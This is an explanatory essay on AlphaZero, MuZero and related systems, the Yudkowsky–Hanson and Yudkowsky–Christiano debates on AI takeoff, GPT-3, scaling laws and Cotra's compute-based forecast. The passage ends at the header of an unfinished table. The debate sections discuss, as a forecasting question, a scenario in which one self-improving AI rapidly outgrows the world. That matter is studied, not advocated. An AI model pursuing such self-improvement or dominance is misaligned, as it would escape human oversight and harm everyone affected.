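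A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation. The times for chess and shogi changed little, but AlphaZero now took 30 hours to surpass the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo, and its full training in Go lasted 13 days, up from 34 hours. The network trained on 16 TPUs, down from 64.

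The table gives AlphaZero's match results from both papers. Its opponent in Go was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Match | 2017, 100 games each | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

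### Objections to the Stockfish match

Chess experts were impressed by the 2017 games, but several questioned the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad made these objections:

- Both programs had exactly one minute for each move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and a fixed limit made that useless.
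- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and with too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed.
- The "4 hours" of learning was "highly misleading" given the hardware.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that Stockfish had in effect run on his laptop while AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer. This was not quite right, because AlphaZero used the 5,000 TPUs only in training and played the match on one machine with four TPUs.

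The 2018 match met most of these objections. Each program had three hours for a game plus 15 seconds for each move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship it won. AlphaZero also won by large margins against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. It still beat Stockfish when AlphaZero had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

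Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent of games. With a draw counted as half a point, AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 to about 57 per cent. Several conditions had changed at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. The computing power needed for training also remained an obstacle for others. In Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, Stockfish contributor Daylen Yang said AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

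AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish matters less for judging how general the method is. Stockfish relied on many years of work by people who knew chess, so a method designed for Go would have shown its generality even if it had only drawn the match.

### What stayed fixed

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, the same network architecture and almost the same hyperparameters for all three games. Silver and colleagues took most of these settings from AlphaGo Zero, which they had tuned for Go. Chess and shogi therefore tested whether the method worked on games it had not been tuned for. DQN had a similar but much larger test, on 44 games left out of its tuning.

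Each game had its own network, and the table shows what else varied.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids of numbers that describe a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network's output can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Self-play games in 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

The first two rows come from the rules. A chess position includes the location of every type of piece, castling rights and the number of repetitions, while Go needs little more than the recent positions of the stones. The choice of encoding seems to have mattered little to the outcome. Silver and colleagues report that training worked with many reasonable encodings, and that a plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength in chess and shogi, though training was slightly slower.

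AlphaZero adds noise to its search, which makes it try moves that the network rates as unlikely. The researchers set the noise according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. In 2018 they listed one more setting that differed between games, the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training. They also supplied the rules, a network suited to grids, and a limit on game length.

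AlphaZero's loop relies on several properties that chess, shogi and Go share. Both players see the whole position, and a move always has the same effect, so the search can work out exactly where a sequence of moves leads. A program can apply the rules perfectly and with little computation, which makes it possible to play tens of millions of games. The rules also determine the result, so nobody has to judge whether AlphaZero did well. Finally, there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, so self-play supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, from random beginner to champion.

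Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested in the blog post *AlphaZero* that the method could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning any in which the players see everything. That was a reasonable inference from three such games, two of which had played no part in the original design. They also acknowledged that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified tasks, and called AlphaZero a step towards overcoming this. The evidence for that claim was weaker, because the matches tested trained networks only under the rules they had learned, and researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs with unusual play.

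### Learning the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In their system, MuZero, a network learns to do this with three functions. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for positions.

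MuZero can search through predicted futures without a simulator. Training compares its predictions for up to five steps ahead with the rewards that followed, with later value estimates or final results, and with the search's choices. The loss is like AlphaZero's, with an added term for errors in the predicted reward. The hidden state need not resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

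MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Unlike AlphaZero, it didn't need a simulator to search ahead, but it still trained by playing millions of games in software that enforced the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and recorded the winner. People sometimes say that MuZero mastered games without being given the rules, but this is true only of its search.

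The change let MuZero play Atari games, since no one had to write out their rules for the search. Across 57 games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human tester's, on the same scale as DQN's scores. R2D2, the previous best method, scored 1,921 per cent, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. The median does not reflect MuZero's failure in Venture.

Schrittwieser and colleagues changed more settings to adapt MuZero to Atari than AlphaZero had needed to switch between board games. They cut the simulations per move from 800 to 50, introduced a discount rate of 0.997, used a different measure of error for rewards and values, and gave the network the last 32 screens and actions as input. Search also helped less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move and gained nothing beyond about 100, whereas in Go it kept improving with far longer searches.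 The researchers suggest that its learned model may have been less accurate for Atari.

### Hidden cards and new algorithms

MuZero did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model predicted only one outcome for each action, which leaves out dice and other chance events. Hidden information makes this kind of search hard because a poker player who doesn't know the opponent's cards can't look ahead from the true position. The value of a bet also depends on what the opponent will conclude from it. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can tell that any bet means a strong hand, so good players sometimes have to bluff.

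*Student of Games* (2021) introduced a method of the same name that adds game-theoretic reasoning to search and self-play. The method beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and the best existing one at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually secret. Its developers also proved that its play approaches perfection as computing power and the accuracy of its estimates increase. They claimed "strong performance" in chess and Go, short of the superhuman play reported for AlphaZero.

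DeepMind hoped from the start that its methods would be useful outside games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding, reducing energy use and finding new materials as structured problems where similar techniques might help. Later successes came on problems that researchers could restate as games with automatic scoring, as DeepMind did for mathematical proofs with AlphaProof.

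Matrix multiplication is one such problem. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaTensor, rediscovered Strassen's method and then found algorithms for some larger sizes that were faster than any previously known.

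AlphaTensor needed additions to AlphaZero's loop, including artificially generated training data and a way to exploit the symmetries of the problem (DeepMind, 2022). AlphaZero had gained generality by dropping the symmetries of Go, but the researchers had to put this kind of knowledge back in for the new task. Older methods also remained competitive. Two Austrian researchers used a conventional computer search to improve one of AlphaTensor's algorithms three days after the paper appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

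*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to short programs that sort lists. A computer can automatically test whether such a program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. The system, AlphaDev, needed a new way to represent positions, because a position in this game is a half-written program. According to He (2023), AlphaDev represents the program and predicts its effects on the computer's memory and registers, small stores inside the processor. The resulting routines became part of the LLVM standard C++ library, which millions of programmers use.

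## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero implied for forecasts

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a long debate about how suddenly machines might overtake people. Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", in which one AI system improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson also thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, explains that he expected AIs, their owners and the firms around them to improve together, because no single project could do the work alone. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side.

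### The exchange of October 2017

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed that AlphaGo Zero played better without the openings and tactics Go players had developed over centuries. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to stop AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. On Hanson's view, it would also be hard for one laboratory to pull far ahead, since adapting AI to any field would take components from many suppliers, but AlphaGo Zero had few components. Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any of the self-improvement on which Yudkowsky had based most of his case.

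Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI, so he argued indirectly. Humans have some ability that lets them master many fields, and AlphaGo lacks it. He reasoned that if progress would be slow and piecemeal even for machines with this ability, it should have been at least as slow for machines without it. He also expected the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, while the real world is full of facts that take time to collect. That might be true, he wrote, but people who relied on it should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

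Some of Yudkowsky's evidence was weaker than it looked. He noted that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, but that was the hardware for playing a match, and training used far more. The comparison between three days and several centuries also depends on what one counts. A reader of the post estimated that people have played about 5 trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero's 5 million. But by the same reader's figures, a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many games as one expert. Other readers objected that people learn Go largely by solving problems and discussing games, so a count of games leaves out most of their study.

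Hanson replied that a FOOM would require one small system to outgrow the rest of the world on a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over all those tasks, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Programs sort lists far better than any clerk, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. It deserved praise, but one more tool was little evidence about whether such tools would ever be enough.

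Hanson doubted it because of how ordinary software is written. Programmers have had powerful simple tools for decades, but they still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and most of their effort goes into managing the complexity. He expected broadly capable AI to be similar. He admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong, and said the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest, broadest systems people built. A reader suggested a more specific test of whether AI systems would keep becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

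### Four separate claims

The two men were arguing about several things at once, and a forecaster can accept some of them without the others.

| Claim | What Yudkowsky's view predicts | What Hanson's view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A few simple methods suffice | A short list of ideas covers most tasks, and hand-built parts disappear | Simple methods win on single tasks; broad ability takes thousands of small improvements and a great deal of stored knowledge |
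| Many fields advance together | A system that masters one demanding field can soon learn others | Each field waits for its own tools and data |
| Progress is abrupt | Capability sometimes leaps far beyond the earlier trend | Capability grows through many modest steps |
| One developer gets far ahead | Improvements stay with the project that finds them | Improvements spread, and rivals keep up |

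A simple method might spread to every company within a year, which would support Yudkowsky's view that a few methods suffice and Hanson's view that no developer will get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero bears mainly on the question of methods. It was also an abrupt advance by one developer, but in a single game. It offers almost no evidence about whether fields advance together, because its network could play only Go.

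### How much chess and shogi added

Two months later AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much this should have changed anyone's mind:

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

*F* is the view that a few methods suffice, *M* is the view that AI needs many specialised ones, and *E* is the evidence, success in both new games. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence was under each view.

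Suppose, for illustration, that someone who holds *F* gives the method a 90 per cent chance of success in each new game, and someone who holds *M* gives it 25 per cent. If chess and shogi are independent tests, the ratio of the probabilities of success in both is 0.9² to 0.25², or about 13 to 1. But the two games are similar. If success in chess practically guarantees success in shogi on either view, the second game adds almost nothing and the ratio is about 0.9 to 0.25, or 3.6 to 1. Chess also has a lot in common with Go, which the method had already mastered, so someone who holds *M* might give it 45 per cent in chess instead of 25, which would lower the ratio to about 2 to 1.

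The table shows how each ratio changes the probability a person gives *F*, starting from 25 per cent.

| Assumption about the games | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *F* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 13 to 1 | 81% |
| Chess guarantees shogi | 3.6 to 1 | 55% |
| Chess guarantees shogi, and Go had made chess more likely | 2 to 1 | 40% |

Chess was at least a real test, because informed people disagreed about it beforehand. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. Another argued that chess favours a program that searches fast over one that evaluates each position slowly with a large network, because the board is small, counting the pieces shows fairly well who is ahead, and sharp tactics often decide the game. This second reader would have been surprised if a chess program like AlphaGo could keep up with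 Stockfish on equal hardware. After AlphaZero's win, he estimated that it had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power in the match, and that Stockfish might have done about as well with the same power. Even if he was right, the method had learned to play chess at a very high level.

Ratios of 2 or 3.6 seem more reasonable than 13, given how many properties the three games share. Hanson could go further and reject the 25 per cent. He thinks simple tools often do very well on particular tasks, so he might have given AlphaZero nearly the same chance as Yudkowsky would. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the result would be no evidence either way. Success on tasks where Hanson expected a simple tool to fail would distinguish the two views, but board games are not obviously among those tasks.

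### Christiano's case for gradual progress

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading defender of gradual progress after Hanson was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be software copies of scanned brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced so much faster. Christiano's 2018 argument doesn't depend on that forecast or on AI being complicated.

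Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Many people usually work on a goal that is worth a lot of money, and things that many people work on usually improve in modest steps. He presents these as tendencies with exceptions. His view still allows for enormous change. AI Impacts, a research group, records his definition of a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

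Go looks like a counterexample. Christiano estimated in 2021 that DeepMind's self-taught program was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that self-play tends to inflate, he put DeepMind about ten years ahead of the trend. He granted this was a big jump, but hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did, so a lot of easy progress remained.

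He thought the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was much closer to the trend. That match did not astonish forecasters either. Shortly before the first game, the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65 and 64 per cent chance of winning, respectively, though Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given it 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a nearly complete technology may have almost none of the final effect. Chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan as ours, yet chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, while AI developers select directly for usefulness, and qualities that people try to improve tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one example we have of general intelligence appearing. He added that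 AlphaGo had broken the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new to AI research.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021 the two men argued over EfficientZero, which had cut practice to about two hours per Atari game. It adapts MuZero, whose training signals are only a few numbers for each step. EfficientZero also compares its predicted hidden state with the one it computes from the actual next screen. That comparison involves hundreds of numbers, so the system learns more from each frame. Its average and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best for that amount of play.

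Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because it was a leap in a line of work that DeepMind cared about. He also pointed out that we learn little from a score 2.8 times higher, because we don't know how hard the extra points are to get. It would be better to know how much more play the older method needs to catch up. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as much.

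Christiano suspected the figure was higher than that but was not very surprised. He guessed that the best methods had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain was unusual but not extraordinary. MuZero hadn't been designed for such short practice and had never held the record for it. The record belonged to a small academic group, whose method predicted future states well but did no search. Combining the two methods would have been an obvious way to beat both. If DeepMind had recently made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new team only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such progress.

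The underlying disagreement was about where powerful AI will come from. Christiano confirmed that his view depends on it coming from a crowded field with heavy investment, and few people were working on EfficientZero's problem, learning Atari games from two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance might come from a neglected area like this. EfficientZero can't settle the disagreement, because it had no large effect outside its own field. Christiano said he would have been really surprised if it had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots.

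He also objected to treating single leaps as victories. Suppose one forecaster gives a leap in some field a 10 per cent chance each year and another gives it 30 per cent. In a year with a leap, the second forecaster assigned three times as much probability to what happened. In a year without one, the first assigned more, 90 per cent against 70, and five such years are enough to cancel the second's advantage from one leap. A fair comparison therefore has to include the uneventful years, which people rarely write blog posts about. The two men tried to find near-term events to bet on, such as the quality of machine translation in 2024, but had trouble finding any on which their predictions clearly differed.

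### Simple methods and human knowledge

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched about 700 pages of the original debate for predictions that later events could test, and credited each one to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by the outcome. Hanson scored slightly higher. Readers disputed several of these judgments, sometimes because they disagreed about what the two men had predicted.

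On methods, the record favours Yudkowsky. Hanson had called Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand as logical statements, a promising approach. Cyc eventually had some 25 million statements, but modern AI has made no use of it. Instead, researchers in most areas adopted a single network design, the transformer. Language models became far more capable over several years while their basic design stayed simple, which comes close to meeting the test that Hanson's reader proposed in 2017.

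It is harder to say how many ideas this took. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, while Hanson had expected thousands of small ones and a few large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much various changes reduced the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance. In logarithmic terms, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains it reconstructs at the scale of 2023 models. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects and together contributed about 10 per cent. The result depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments and on which older method is the starting point, but it fits a short list of important ideas better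 than a long one.

Hanson's view of the importance of knowledge has held up better. AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding what people knew about Go, whereas language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. The review points out that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for the architecture. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, also started from human games. Yudkowsky inferred from Go that accumulated human skill counts for little, but this has so far held mainly where a program can generate its own experience and check the result automatically. But Hanson wrongly expected that people would have to enter the knowledge by hand.

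### Breadth and speed

Language models also support Yudkowsky's view that fields advance together, because training on general text improved translation, programming and many other skills in the same system. Neither he nor Hanson had tried to estimate how strongly scores in different fields rise together. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view ruled out something like GPT-3, and that he had argued at the time that people design cars without a special "Car Design Cortex". The review searched the debate for that argument and could not find it. It did find his claim that a machine able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs, which is similar but does not address whether the machine's design would be simple.

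In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". After GPT-3 he repeated the point about how little complexity a general system needs. This is fair as a comparison with Hanson, but Yudkowsky still failed to predict the speed. He also concluded that if systems become very capable just by growing larger, they might stay near human level for some time before any starts to improve itself rapidly.

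World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's definition has not yet been tested. Steady growth up to now would not count against Yudkowsky, who expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until a sufficiently powerful AI transforms the world almost at once. The history of language models is easier to interpret. Much of their progress came from larger training runs, and scaling laws partly predicted the gains, which fits Christiano's view better than a sudden discovery would. However, smooth improvement in the quantity that developers measure does not guarantee that particular abilities will develop smoothly.

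### How far ahead the leaders get

Yudkowsky had often described the danger as a "brain in a box in a basement", a small project that finds the right algorithm and overtakes everyone else. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But from 2012 to 2020 the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and nearly every major advance relied on that growth. The review counts this as Hanson's most important success. The two large gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are further evidence against the basement scenario, because both grow with compute and so help a rich company more than a small project.

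Ideas also spread more easily than Yudkowsky had expected. He had thought that AI projects would have incompatible designs, so an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Once most researchers were using transformers, a better transformer could help with speech, images and text. This shared design also made it harder for one developer to keep an advantage. Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that trained systems don't combine so easily. Averaging the weights of two networks usually works only if they began training from the same point, and developers mostly train each new model from scratch.

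About a year after GPT-3's release, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo judged that OpenAI had been one or two years ahead of everyone else. That is a long time in this industry, but competitors caught up without OpenAI's code. Followers can also learn from a leader's products. In 2023, hobbyists were training versions of LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights they could download, on text written by GPT-4. This narrowed the gap, but the resulting models were still much weaker than GPT-4.

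By 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, with open-weight models following, and none had the kind of lead that Yudkowsky had described. This supports Hanson's view of the period in which people do most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about what happens once a system can do that work itself. A lead of a few months might then matter much more than it did in the years after GPT-3, but we can't infer how much more from past leads among human-run laboratories.

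## GPT-3 and tasks a model was not built for

AlphaZero needed a new network and a new round of training for each game. In May 2020 OpenAI published results for GPT-3, a single trained system that could translate, answer trivia questions, add numbers and unscramble words. OpenAI had trained it only to predict how text continues, not specifically for any of these tasks.

### Learning to predict text

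A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

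Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *T* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

This one objective can teach many skills because people have written down examples of so many. If a web page gives a German sentence followed by its English translation, a model that can translate will predict the English words better than one that can't. A model that can add is more likely to predict "143" after "98 plus 45 is". When a comment describes what the next few lines of code do, a model that can program will predict those lines better.

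A user gives GPT-3 a task by writing text for it to continue. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). They did not change the model's weights for any of these tests. Until then, researchers had usually retrained a language model on thousands of examples of each task.

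With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia test. The best earlier system, which could search a large collection of documents, scored 68 per cent. GPT-3 also solved 65 per cent of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57 per cent. It could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, but it did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

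These results show generality of system, and some also show generality of adaptation. In one task, the researchers put random punctuation marks and spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the examples seem to have taught it something. Brown and colleagues could not confirm this, and they left open how much GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt and how much it recognises tasks from training.

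### What human text supplied

AlphaZero learned from scratch, whereas GPT-3 learned from text full of examples of people translating, calculating and explaining. It trained on 300 billion tokens, about three-fifths from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. A person reading four words a second without a break would need more than 1,600 years to read that much.

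GPT-3's skills were uneven in ways that reflect its training text, which was mostly English. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 39.5 when translating Romanian into English, almost level with the best earlier system at 39.9. When translating English into Romanian, it scored 21.0, while the best earlier system scored 38.5. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that language models' accuracy in arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers in a problem occur in ordinary text.

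Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17 of them, so memorisation alone is unlikely to explain its correct answers. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating.

Training GPT-3 required an enormous record of people doing the tasks, in place of a simulator, game rules or a hand-written reward. For forecasters, the breadth of its abilities is therefore good evidence about other tasks that people describe in writing, but weaker evidence about work that leaves little text.

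### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger model would be better. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula, a power law:

$$L(X) = \left(\frac{X_0}{X}\right)^{\alpha_X}$$

*X* can be the model's number of parameters (weights), the amount of training text or the amount of compute, as long as the other two do not limit its performance. *X*<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>X</sub> are constants fitted to the results. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers made little difference within a wide range.

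For compute, the exponent α was about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The improvement is slow but steady enough for a developer to fit the formula to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. GPT-3 and its smaller versions extended the trend by two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure from the predicted line.

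In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula covers model size and data together:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains *E* as the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. It explains the second term as the error from using a network of limited size, and the third as the error from training on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted values of 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

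For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the third term, so GPT-3 had too little text for its size. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a model a quarter as large could train on four times as much text with the same compute. The predicted loss for that model is 1.69 + 0.10 + 0.17, or 1.96. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training very large models on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in about equal proportion, and supported this by training Chinchilla, which beat a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

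The 2020 law predicted losses well, but its advice on how to allocate compute lasted only two years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law.

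### From unsolved problems to compute

Forecasters had often worked from lists of things machines couldn't do, as in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave a reason to look at compute instead. He wrote that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build human knowledge into their programs because it helps with the computers they have. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, so within a few years a general method that can use more computation does better than one built on human knowledge.

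If Sutton is right, a forecaster can focus less on whether anyone knows how to solve a given problem and more on how much compute will soon be available to general methods. Scaling laws made this approach more precise by relating compute to a model's loss, which is measurable.

The most detailed forecast of this kind was Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when someone would be able to afford it. Her main formula was

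$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- *F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs in each subjective second, roughly the time a person would take over the same thinking. Cotra centred her estimate on 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her central figure for the human brain.
- *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>. *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of samples of experience needed to train a model of that size, with *K* and α taken from research on scaling.
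- *H* is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience that each sample requires.

Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute by more than 30 million. She thought short-horizon models could do a lot of useful work, such as customer service and routine programming. TabNine, a code-completion service, already used a model trained to predict the next token in about 2 million files of code. But a transformative system might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting many years.

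Cotra's median requirement ranged from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> operations, depending on the horizon, whereas GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. She based three further anchors on the computation done by evolution, the size of the human genome and the computation in one human lifetime. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she reserved 10 per cent of her probability for the case in which all the anchors are far too low. After adding forecasts of hardware prices, spending and better algorithms, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

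The forecast assumes that compute is the main bottleneck and that existing methods would produce transformative AI with enough of it. It treats new algorithms as ways to get more out of the same compute. A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the work, argued that she assumed very little, since anyone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a larger requirement and a different trend. That is true, but the date then depends on figures for data that can't be taken from the scaling laws.

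Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares some of Cotra's inputs with estimates that the research group Epoch AI had made by 2026. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. She expected better algorithms to make compute about 1.3 times as productive each year, but the later estimate was 3 times. Effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, it would grow about 140,000-fold at the higher rate and 600-fold at the lower one.

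Cotra had based this input mainly on a study of image classifiers, and had said it was the input she had studied least. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, moves its forecast date to about 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a date in the 2050s for transformative AI is no longer plausible. That may be right, but it is a judgment about other forecasts, because nobody has built such a system yet. Trends in compute can be measured, but the amount of compute that transformative AI requires is still a guess based on brains and evolution. Yudkowsky had rejected these anchors for this reason and expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that no change that large has happened so far.

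### Sudden gains in ability

A developer might use a scaling law to predict that the next model will have a loss of 1.96 instead of 2.00, but not to predict what it will be able to do. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tasks, with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols | Unreversing words |
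|---|---|---|---|---|
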